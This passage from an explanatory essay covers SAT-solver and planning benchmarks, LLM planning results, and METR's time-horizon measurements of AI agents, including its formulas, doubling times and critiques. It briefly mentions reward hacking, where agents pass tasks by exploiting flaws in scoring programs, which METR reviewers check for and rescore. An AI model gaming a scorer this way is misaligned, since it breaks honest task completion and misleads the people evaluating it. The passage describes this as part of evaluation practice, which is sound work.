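| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

The three new solvers solved an average of 94 instances on the old machine, and the three old solvers solved an average of 80 on the new one. The virtual best solver of each group solved 124. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware.

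Old solvers on the old machine solved an average of 53 instances. Switching only to new solvers added 41 to that average and switching only to the new machine added 27, but switching both added 138. MapleSat19 won the 2019 competition, yet it was the weakest of the new solvers on the old machine. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it to modern hardware.

However, they did not check the solvers' answers, and some were wrong. Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) call the experiment "bogus" for this reason in *The SAT Museum*. On one instance, zChaff reported within 0.1 seconds that a solution existed when there was none, and Grasp made the same mistake. Biere and colleagues found other instances on which solvers disagreed, and say accounting for them makes the new software look much better. If so, the near-tie understates what algorithms contributed.

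Competition rules now guard against such errors. The SAT Competition's 2026 *Output Format* requires a main-track solver that finds a problem unsatisfiable to write a proof for a separate program to check. A solver that reports finding a solution must print it.

### Thirty years of winners on one machine

Biere and colleagues repaired the code of old competition winners to run on modern systems. They then ran solvers from 1992 to 2022 on problems from six competitions between 2002 and 2022, using identical machines and a limit of 5,000 seconds. Recent solvers finished more problems on all six sets. Solvers improved slowly in most years, with larger jumps every three to five years. One jump came around 2005, when the winning team ran a preprocessor called SatElite before a CDCL solver. Another came between 2016 and 2020, depending on the test set.

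This resembles the history of CPLEX, including the importance of simplifying problems before the search. Biere and colleagues wrote partly to rebut the claim that SAT solving had seen no major breakthrough for almost two decades. Their data show large gains in that time, though these came from methods that developers added to CDCL rather than from a replacement for it.

All four researchers acknowledge that they compete in the SAT competition or help to organize it. Developers tune their solvers on past competition problems. The 2022 winner, built from the 2021 winner, beat its predecessor on the 2021 problems. But the chart ranks the 2021 winner slightly higher on the 2022 problems, which neither team had seen. Tuning could therefore explain some year-to-year gains, but it does not explain the long-run trend well, because recent winners also lead on the 2002 problems.

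The gains don't carry over to every use of a solver. In incremental solving, a program runs a solver on a series of related problems. Biere and colleagues cite a study of this use by Kochemazov, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva. On optimization problems solved this way, competition winners from 2016 to 2020 did no better than the much older MiniSat, except on two families of problems.

More hardware mostly saves time. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) reports that the best sequential entry in the 2026 competition solved 276 problems within 5,000 seconds each. KIT's own solver, Mallob, solved 300 within 1,000 seconds each on 32 cores, and 301 within 200 seconds each on 800 cores. The 800-core run had one fifth the time limit of the 32-core run but five times the total processor time.

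Researchers have also begun to use large language models (LLMs), the AI models behind chatbots, to write parts of solvers. Search rules written by LLMs in AutoSAT, a system by Yiwen Sun and others, outperformed MiniSat on 12 of 19 test sets but outperformed the stronger Kissat on only 4.

### Planning as a search problem

Classical planning is the basic form of formal planning. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can take place, and effects, which are the changes it makes.

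Blocksworld is the standard toy example in automated planning. Suppose block C sits on block A, while block B stands alone on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The action "move B onto C" has the precondition that nothing sits on B or C. Its effects are that B is on C and that C's top is no longer free.

A planner that achieves one part of the goal and then turns to the other has to undo the first. If it puts A on B first, it must take A off again before it can move B. If it puts B on C first, A is stuck under both of them. The shortest plan moves C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B, so its first move achieves neither part of the goal.

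Classical planning is at least as hard as MIP in the worst case, but the problems used in competitions are often easier. *The Deterministic Part of IPC-4* (2011), an overview of the 2004 competition, notes that in most benchmark domains (types of problem, each with its own set of actions), a program can find some plan in polynomial time, while finding the best plan is NP-hard. In Blocksworld, a program can always put every block on the table and then build the goal from the bottom up, which takes at most two moves per block.

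### How LAMA stayed competitive for twelve years

Researchers have held the International Planning Competition every two or three years since 1998. *The 2023 International Planning Competition* (Taitler, Alford and colleagues, 2024) describes the competition's three classical tracks. In the optimal track, only a lowest-cost plan counts. The satisficing track accepts any valid plan but gives more points for lower-cost ones, and the agile track rewards speed.

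LAMA won the competition in 2011. It looks for landmarks, which are facts that every plan must make true at some point. In the tower example, one landmark is that A's top is free. LAMA uses the landmarks still missing to estimate how far it is from the goal. After finding one plan, it keeps looking for better ones.

The organizers ran LAMA again as a baseline in 2018 and 2023. *An Overview of the International Planning Competition* (Coles, Coles and colleagues, 2019) and *International Planning Competition 2023 Classical Tracks* (Fišer and Pommerening, 2023) report the results.

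| Year and track | Best entrant | LAMA | LAMA's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, satisficing | 123 | 107 | 7th |
| 2018, agile | 56.1 | 52.7 | 2nd |
| 2023, satisficing | 71.86 | 68.76 | 4th |
| 2023, agile | 40.25 | 40.28 | 1st |

The agile scores allow a rough check on speed. A planner that solves a task in T seconds earns 1 − log(T)/log(300) points, or a full point if it needs less than a second, so a tenfold speedup adds 0.4 points on any task that used to take between ten seconds and five minutes. LAMA finished 0.03 points ahead of the official winner. An entrant ten times faster than LAMA on just 25 tasks in that range, and equal to it elsewhere, would have led by ten points. By Gurobi's own figures, its MIP solver became 43 times faster in the eight years to 2017, so progress in satisficing planning looks more like progress in LP after 2004 than like progress in MIP.

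Progress in the number of tasks solved may have slowed even before LAMA won. *The LAMA Planner* (2014) compares LAMA with two earlier competition winners, FF and Fast Downward, on tasks from 1998 to 2006. LAMA solved more tasks than FF but fewer than Fast Downward, and its advantage over Fast Downward was that it found lower-cost plans.

Optimal planners improved more clearly, at least until 2018. Coles and colleagues recall that in 2008 blind search, which doesn't estimate the distance to the goal, solved one more instance than the winner. In 2018 the winner solved 126 tasks and blind search solved 84. In 2023 they solved 77 and 50, so the winner's lead was about 50% both times. The number of tasks solved may greatly understate the gain in speed, because each additional step in a plan can multiply the work.

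### What the rules reward

Planning competitions avoid some of the problems that affect commercial solver benchmarks. The organizers run every program on the same hardware, publish the code, and keep the domains secret. The rules for the International Planning Competition's 2023 learning track, for example, withheld the domains from entrants to prevent fine-tuning. Earlier competitions announced their domains in advance, so teams could adapt supposedly general planners by hand. A lecture in Linköping University's *Performance and Portfolios* (2019) quotes a "somewhat exaggerated" planner rule from the 2008 results that began by checking whether the domain's name started with "PS".

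The secrecy requires new domains for each competition, so scores from different years cannot be compared directly. The winning satisficing score was 123 in 2018 and 72 in 2023. The two competitions can be compared only through a baseline such as LAMA, whose rank depends partly on how well the new domains suit it.

The choice of domains also favors planners that support more of the planning language. In 2023, the Rubik's Cube domain required conditional effects, which occur only in certain states, but half of the 22 optimal-track competitors supported them poorly or not at all. The planner CEGAR++ solved 65 tasks overall but none in that domain, where the three leading planners each solved ten. Solving ten there would have moved it from fifth place to second.

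Many entries were portfolios, which divide the available time among several methods or choose one to suit the task. A portfolio can win without containing a new algorithm, much as a virtual best solver beats each of its members. There were also fewer independent attempts than entries, since the 65 classical entries in 2023 came from 24 code bases and one person had contributed to 34 of the entries. Fišer and Pommerening asked the audience not to treat the winners as the state of the art and everything else as obsolete.

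### Language models on planning problems

Unlike automated planners, LLMs read a problem as text and write out a plan with no guarantee that it works. PlanBench, a 2023 test set, includes 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks and plans of 2 to 16 steps. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues found that the best conventional LLM they tested solved 62.6% of these problems. When they disguised the names of the actions and relations without changing the underlying problems, no conventional LLM reached 5%.

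In 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before answering. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% of the disguised ones, and 37.3% when random strings replaced the names. The ordinary version of the test was therefore saturated about a year after publication, whereas editions of MIPLIB lasted about seven years.

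The saturation did not extend to longer plans. On 110 problems with 6 to 20 blocks, which needed at least 20 steps, o1-preview solved 23.6%. Of 100 impossible problems, it recognized only 27 as impossible and produced full, invalid plans for 54. Fast Downward solved all the standard problems in 0.12 seconds each, compared with 40 seconds for o1-preview.

In July 2025, *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* compared nine LLMs with Fast Downward and concluded that the LLMs still needed classical planners to perform consistently. Results from newer models soon weakened that conclusion. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks in eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. Each LLM had one attempt per task, without tools, and a separate program checked its plan. The classical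 planners had 30 minutes on one processor core.

| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

DecStar and Scorpion Maidu won tracks of the 2023 competition. Corrêa and Seipp helped write Scorpion Maidu, so they had no obvious incentive to show that an LLM could beat it.

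Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 tasks is too small to settle which system is better. Gemini 3 Pro solved 39 Blocksworld tasks with random names but only 35 with ordinary names, which suggests that scores from single attempts can vary by several tasks per domain. The domains also favour learned strategies. They come from the competition's learning track, where entrants study a domain before solving new problems in it. According to the International Planning Competition's *IPC 2023* slides, the organizers could generate a plan for every task using a strategy specific to its domain. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks in Spanner, where an agent collects tools and tightens nuts, while Scorpion Maidu solved 30. In Rovers, which requires coordinating several vehicles, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 31.

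Still, the improvement is far larger than the noise, and memorized domains explain only part of it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning showed that it often recognized four of the domains despite their random names, but it lost only seven tasks in total across the four it never recognized. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, October 2026) found a larger effect in the LLM it tested. Renaming every relation cut that model's success rate on short Blocksworld problems from 67.5% to 40%. Renaming doesn't change the length of the shortest plan, so plan length alone doesn't determine how hard a task is for an LLM.

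The rise from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 is also hard to turn into a growth rate, because it mainly reflects a change of method, as the jump from DPLL to CDCL did. GPT-5 is a reasoning model, and GPT-4.1 was not. The versions Corrêa and colleagues tested date from April and August 2025, so a chart by release date would show a tenfold increase in four months. That interval understates how long the change took, since OpenAI had released o1-preview, also a reasoning model, the year before. Extending the record of classical planners or earlier LLMs would have given a forecaster little reason to expect the increase.

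The comparison doesn't hold hardware constant either. The classical planners solved some tasks in seconds on one core, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of GPU memory. The comparison also leaves out optimal planning, where Corrêa and colleagues say classical planners still have a decisive advantage. An LLM can write a short plan, but it doesn't guarantee that no shorter one exists.

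Newer tests vary the questions as well as the size of the problems. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) uses ACPBench-Hard, which covers 13 domains and eight kinds of task, including questions about single actions, states and whole plans. Like PlanBench, ACPBench-Hard draws on the planning community's standard problem generators, so researchers can generate larger problems when models can solve the existing ones.

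## Measuring the length of task that AI agents can complete

Researchers can lengthen a Blocksworld problem by adding blocks, but they have no similar way to lengthen tasks such as debugging a program or training a small neural network, and nobody can count the steps in those tasks in advance. METR therefore bases its time horizon on how long skilled people take to do them.

### From human working times to a time horizon

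METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, uses 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Many are similar to one another, so METR groups them into about 80 families. A program can score each task as pass or fail.

METR times the tasks by hiring professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience to do them. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it usually uses an expert's estimate. The contractors start each task without background knowledge of it, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours'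 work for a new hire than for someone who already knows the project.

METR then connects the AI model to a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and returns their results. It chooses the scaffold using a small practice set of tasks, then runs the agent on every task in the main set, typically six to eight times. Reviewers look for reward hacking, in which an agent passes by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task, and rescore any runs where they find it.

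Finally, METR fits a curve to the passes and failures. The predicted probability that an agent completes a task of human length t is

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is 1/(1 + 1), or one half, whatever the value of β. The formula gives an S-shaped logistic curve when plotted against the logarithm of t. METR chooses the h and β that make the agent's results most likely. It weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

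The same curve gives an 80% time horizon. Setting the probability to 0.8 makes (t/h)^β equal to 1/4, so

80% time horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Suppose an agent has a time horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, which is roughly what METR's figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 imply. Its 80% horizon is then 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6) hours, or about 71 minutes. The curve also predicts that the agent will complete 66% of four-hour tasks and 30% of 48-hour tasks.

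Both horizons come from one curve, so they aren't independent measurements. In a January note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) acknowledged that an agent can lower its 80% horizon by doing better on tasks it usually fails. The extra successes on long tasks make the whole curve shallower.

An agent with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can succeed consistently on some of them and fail consistently on others. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, near GPT-5's time horizon on the older task suite, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same pattern across 26 AI models. If runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts should have been all passes or all failures, but the actual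 share was 83%. Repeating a run therefore adds little information, and the precision of a time horizon is limited much more by the number of tasks than by the number of runs.

### The doubling time from 2019 to 2026

In its first results, published in March 2025, METR found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published that August, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In January 2026, METR used a new task suite to estimate doubling times of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

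Forecasters can therefore get very different growth rates from the same chart, depending on the starting date they choose. With a doubling time of 196 days, METR's figure for the whole series, the horizon becomes 3.6 times longer in a year, compared with 17 times longer with a doubling time of 89 days.

In early 2026, METR measured a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. In May, it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

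METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), introduced much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a doubling time of about 3.6 months (110 days). He also reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. That is longer than any task in the January suite. Most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates.

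The new doubling time falls between January's estimates of 89 and 131 days. METR had changed the tasks and added newer models, so the comparison can't show whether growth has sped up or slowed down.

The open-ended tasks gave weaker results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models showed some improvement at designing evaluations. METR rated newer ones, such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. But two verbal ratings are not enough to calculate a doubling time, and METR included only a few such tasks.

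### Running out of long tasks

METR can estimate an agent's time horizon well only if its task suite contains plenty of tasks that the agent fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, and METR's confidence interval for its time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. No task in the suite was longer than 30 hours, so the upper end of that interval came from extending the fitted curve beyond the data. David Rein of METR stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

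Saturation is a bigger problem here than in solver tests, because METR scores only passes and failures and has no solve times to compare. METR has also had to replace its tasks much faster than the curators of MIPLIB, who do so about every seven years. Time Horizon 1.1 came ten months after METR's original suite, and the November update came ten months after that.

Timing people on long tasks takes a lot of skilled work. Three successful attempts at each of thirty 40-hour tasks would take 3,600 hours, nearly two years for one full-time professional, and more if some people fail. In January, METR more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31, but had human times for only five of the 31. The extra tasks still narrowed the uncertainty, as the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate on the old suite to 2.3 times on the new one.

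In a 2026 post, *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher doubted that METR could build enough long software tasks of the same kind to measure agents through the end of the year. Agents had already written a web browser and a compiler, and ported a large game. Such projects would take people weeks or months, though the agents' versions were imperfect. The projects were very well specified, so they don't translate directly into a time horizon, but they suggest that METR's task suite was underestimating what agents could do on at least some long tasks.

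### What changed with the new suite

Solver developers can compare an old test set with a new one by running the same programs on both. METR did this for 14 models when it introduced Time Horizon 1.1. The table shows the time horizons of six of them in minutes.

| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
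| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

On the new suite, the older models' measured horizons fell and the newer models' rose, so the trend became steeper. From the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to GPT-5, released 21 months later, the horizon grew 16-fold on the original suite, doubling every 5.2 months, and 59-fold on the new one, doubling every 3.6 months. Across all models since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the original suite and 131 on the new one.

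None of the AI models had changed. METR had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. It had no strict rule for selecting the new tasks, and it thinks they probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It had also changed the software that runs the agents, but tests of both systems on the same tasks suggested that this made little difference.

The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but this is a weak check because METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite. It joined their old results to the new ones, so the early part of the line was the same in both versions. The later part dipped in the middle and rose at the end, which made the combined series slightly less straight but left its average slope unchanged.

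Like Bixby's chained speedup for CPLEX, this long-run figure depends on results from different sets of problems. METR also can't always get the old models. Koch and colleagues obtained twenty-year-old solvers from their vendors, but AI companies withdraw models from public use within a few years. Other models needed extensive changes to the scaffold before they could attempt the tasks. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, and each withdrawal makes it harder to link results on the next task suite to those on the first.

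### How the curve and the human times affect the result

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, a penalty on steep slopes that had made every curve slightly too shallow. It then examined which other choices could change the results. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a separate analysis from November by the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), focused on the human times. The table combines the findings from both.

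| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Removing the mistaken penalty | recent models fall by up to 20% |
| Fitting other reasonable curves | recent models fall by up to 35% |
| Using only private tasks | Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to 7 |
| Capping every task's length at 8 hours | recent models fall by 10–15% |
| Correcting for random error in human times | leading models fall by perhaps 30%, with 0–60% plausible |
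| Taking failed human attempts into account | horizons rise by 28–47% |
| Assuming a systematic error as large as the spread between people | horizons move by a factor of 2.3 either way |

The shape of the fitted curve affects the estimated horizon because agents sometimes fail tasks that should be trivial for them. A logistic curve assigns almost no probability to such failures unless its slope is shallow, and a shallow curve stays above 50% up to longer task lengths. When METR changed every Opus 4.6 result on tasks under 15 minutes to a pass, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only improved its results. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours.

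METR also tested how well each curve predicted results on task families left out of the fit. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted them best. Estimating a separate slope for each model apparently adds more noise than information.

Random errors in the human times also tend to raise the measured horizons of the best models. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest listed times are disproportionately those whose times were overestimated. If ten tasks all truly take ten hours, an agent that completes the one listed at 30 hours will look more capable than it is.

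METR's treatment of human failures has the opposite effect. METR averages only successful times, so a task that one person finished in two hours and two others gave up on counts as two hours long, though a typical professional would probably take longer. This is why ErnestScribbler's horizon estimates rise when they account for failed attempts.

These changes look large, but they have much less effect on the doubling time, which moved by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried. Doubling all the human times, for instance, would double every horizon without changing the doubling time. Even an error confined to the newest model has a limited effect. From the first GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes to 12 hours, or 7.7 doublings in just under three years. Cutting the 12 hours by 35% would leave 7.1 doublings and lengthen the average doubling time from 4.5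 months to 4.9. As with solvers, the long-run rate is more stable than the measurements at either end.

An error that grows with task length could distort the estimated doubling time more. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR's more skilled contractors had worked on the harder tasks. If METR's times are right for four-minute tasks, but the people who did its eight-hour tasks were twice as fast as typical professionals, the true increase in task length would be 240-fold instead of 120-fold. The true doubling time would then be 13% shorter than the measured one.

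A stable doubling time also doesn't prove that the trend is exponential. On data up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which approaches infinity at a fixed date. But *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four trend shapes to the Time Horizon 1.1 data, and all four fitted about equally well but gave very different forecasts. This is compatible with ErnestScribbler's result, which concerns the rate of an assumed exponential.

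### Whether equal ratios mean equal progress

One objection to extrapolating trends in AI capability is that capability has no natural scale. A benchmark can show that one model is better than another, but not how many times better. A rise from 80% to 90% could reflect a small change in ability or a very large one, depending on which tasks make up the last 20%. Stretching one part of the scale and compressing another would keep the models in the same order but turn a straight trend into a curve, so there would be no definite answer to whether progress is accelerating.

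Solver speed largely avoids this problem, because a solver that takes half as long on an instance is twice as fast on it. The difficulty with solvers is averaging over many instances. AI agents don't have a comparable unit, since most of the interest is in tasks that older agents couldn't do at all.

METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human to complete. Hours have a fixed meaning, and employers already use them to describe the size of a job. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) also found that human time strongly predicts whether an agent will succeed. Agents seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge needed for single steps, so it makes sense to measure them by how long a sequence they can complete. But a task that takes ten times as long isn't necessarily ten times as hard, and a tenfold increase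 in length may not add the same difficulty to short tasks as to long ones.

Nguyen and Fithian tested this last point. METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI model rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a human takes to do it, so going from 3 minutes to 30 adds as much difficulty as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a spline, a flexible curve made of joined pieces, and required only that difficulty never fall as tasks get longer. They also estimated each task's difficulty from the results of all the models that had attempted it.

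Difficulty barely rose with task length between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose in a nearly straight line elsewhere. An AI model that can do most three-minute tasks can therefore do many 30-minute tasks, but the next tenfold increase in length requires a much larger improvement. The spline models also predicted results on unseen task families better than METR's formula did on all twelve of Nguyen and Fithian's measures. Most of the improvement in prediction came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of those horizons moved outside METR's original confidence intervals.

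In the flat region, a tiny difference in ability becomes a large difference in the measured horizon, which probably helps explain why the early GPT-4 figures are so unstable. On the original suite, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 appeared to have a 57% longer horizon than the March version, but on the new suite the gap almost disappeared.

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. When they plotted each model's estimated ability directly, without converting it to minutes, and rescaled the result, they got almost the same chart as METR. Equal increases in ability multiply the odds of success on every task by the same factor, so the ability scale is meaningful on its own. METR's straight line may therefore track ability in this sense better than it tracks the length of tasks agents can do.

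Their analysis gives less support to extending the line. Difficulty may not rise with human time in the same way for tasks of 40 or 400 hours. If the relationship flattens again, horizons will shoot up without much improvement in the models, and if it steepens, horizons will stall even as the models improve. Human time can also be a poor guide to difficulty outside software. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a weak correlation between human time and success on video-understanding tasks, and that another team found human time a poor predictor over a broad range of economically relevant work.

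### Training for the test and working outside it

AI companies train their models on the kinds of task METR uses, much as solver developers tune their programs on MIPLIB. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most for leading models at the time. Most of them were cybersecurity challenges and machine learning engineering, which OpenAI had openly targeted. With so few tasks, passing one or two more could lengthen a model's horizon considerably. The post argues that companies have commercial reasons to train for the same skills, so progress on the chart may not carry over to other work. It doesn't claim that they train for the chart itself.

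METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private, much as Mittelmann keeps some of his LP instances secret. For most models, leaving out the public tasks changes the time horizon by only 5–10%. Opus 4.6 was the exception in the table above. Nearly all of the drop in its time horizon came from the five tasks that METR took from RE-Bench, a public set of machine learning research tasks. On one of them, which involves training a small chatbot, Opus 4.5 failed every time and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time.

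That pattern could mean Opus 4.6 had seen the tasks in training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them. RE-Bench tasks require the agent to optimize something, and Opus 4.6 was unusually good at such tasks in general. METR considers the scores legitimate and attributes the pattern to the small number of tasks. Five of the 228 tasks accounted for most of a five-hour difference.

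METR reports similar exponential trends in other domains, though the time horizons differ greatly. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the benchmarks may share the same faults. The critic who wrote Transformer's *Against the METR graph* replied in a comment that many of the horizons rely on guessed human times, that the tasks are similarly unrealistic, and that companies train aggressively for all of them. However, the critic doesn't show how much of the trend these faults could explain.

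Evidence suggests that the level of the time horizon, at least, doesn't transfer to ordinary work. METR's agents did worse on messier tasks, and they scored substantially lower when people judged their work as a whole than when automatic tests did. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its models did worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original suite.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from inside OpenAI and Google to estimate how long a real task their models could complete 80% of the time. According to Faisal, the estimates were about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes for Google. Naam also estimated METR-style horizons for the same models from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Those horizons were 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google.

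The ratios are rough because they depend on a conversion between two indices and on how each company counts a success. Some requests from employees may also be impossible, an objection Naam lists among the responses to his article. METR's choice of curve doesn't explain the gap, since the alternatives it tried mostly raised the 80% horizons of recent models, which would widen it. A factor of 30 to 40 is about five doublings, so if real work followed METR's trend with a fixed delay, a doubling time of four months would put it roughly 20 months behind. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend predicts. That is a short period, but if the slower growth continues, the doubling time measured on METR's tasks won't apply to ordinary work.

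### How small gains in reliability lengthen tasks

METR's method measures exponential growth without explaining it. One possible explanation starts from METR's observation that agents struggle to string steps together. Suppose a task consists of n steps, the agent completes each with probability p, and one mistake ruins the whole task. Its chance of success is p^n, and the number of steps at which that chance equals one half is

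n = log(0.5) / log(p).

| Success rate per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising an agent's success rate on each step from 99% to 99.9% lets it complete tasks ten times as long, though the improvement would be hard to notice on a single step. Tasks can be longer because the error rate falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. When errors are rare, the number of steps n that an agent has a 50% chance of completing without error is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length of task. If developers cut the error rate by a constant percentage each year, the time horizon grows exponentially. At a doubling time of 131 days, the error rate falls tenfold in about 14 months.

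A solver that checks every combination of yes-or-no decisions can handle only about ten more decisions when it becomes 1,000 times faster, because each added decision doubles the work. Exponential progress in solver speed can therefore produce slow growth in problem size. However, an agent whose error rate per step falls by a factor of 1,000 can complete a sequence 1,000 times as long, so task length grows as fast as reliability improves.

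Agents can become more reliable by correcting their mistakes as well as by making fewer. An agent that gets 99% of steps right and repairs nine out of ten errors has an effective success rate of 99.9% per step. Correcting errors works best on tasks where a computer can check the result, such as programming, where an agent can run tests after each change.

But the simple model doesn't fit METR's data well. It predicts an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon, while the curve fitted for Opus 4.6 puts it at about a tenth. The model also predicts a 0.1% success rate on tasks ten times longer than the 50% horizon, while the fitted curve, with a slope of 0.6, gives 20%. Failures on trivial tasks explain part of the difference. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a pass, the 80% horizon rose to more than a fifth of the 50% horizon.

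Differences between tasks probably explain much of the rest. The model uses one error rate for all tasks, but agents tend to pass a given task every time or fail it every time. An agent might make one error in 10,000 steps on a familiar kind of programming and one in 50 on an unfamiliar kind. Its average success rate across both kinds would fall much more gradually with task length than the formula predicts, because it would still complete many of the long familiar tasks.

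Some steps also matter much more than others. If a research project depends on three decisions, and an agent gets each one right half the time and can't tell from the results when it has chosen badly, the project has at most a 12.5% chance of success, however reliably the agent writes the code.

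## What drives progress: computing power, ideas and research effort

Whether AI agents keep becoming more reliable depends on what has improved them so far. If most of the improvement came from larger training runs, budgets must keep growing for the trend to continue. If it came mostly from better methods, further progress depends on a steady supply of ideas and enough people or machines to find them.

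### Faster machines and narrower ideas in solvers

Measured in doublings, faster machines contributed roughly half of solver progress in both periods studied. They supplied 48% of the gain in Bixby's LP study of 1988 to 2004. In Koch and colleagues' comparison of 2001 to 2020, they supplied 58% of the gain for LP and 43% for MIP. Hardware improved far more slowly in the later period, and so did LP algorithms. With both combined, LP solving speed doubled every 8.6 months in Bixby's study and every 2.7 years in the later one.

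The newer ideas also seem to be narrower. Koch and colleagues' list of MIP techniques from the past two decades includes cuts for network problems and methods that detect symmetry, such as two identical trucks whose routes could be swapped without changing the cost. They observe that most of the additions exploit a special structure or fix a weakness on one class of problems. If a technique makes 5% of instances ten times faster and doesn't affect the rest, the geometric mean speedup is only 1.12, so it takes six such techniques to double the average speed. But Achterberg and Wunderling found that many kinds of cut in CPLEX 12.5 still helped on a wide range of models.

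Much of the work depended on a few experts, such as Gurobi's founders, who brought their knowledge of CPLEX with them. A field like this can lose or gain a large share of its capacity when a handful of people change jobs, which is another reason to expect uneven progress.

### Computing power saved at equal performance

Solver researchers measure progress by timing software on a fixed set of problems. For language models, researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much training computation a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. If an old method needs 100 units of computation and a new one needs 5, the new method saves a factor of 20. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, call this factor a compute-equivalent gain. The 44-fold saving that Hernandez and Brown found for image classifiers is an early example.

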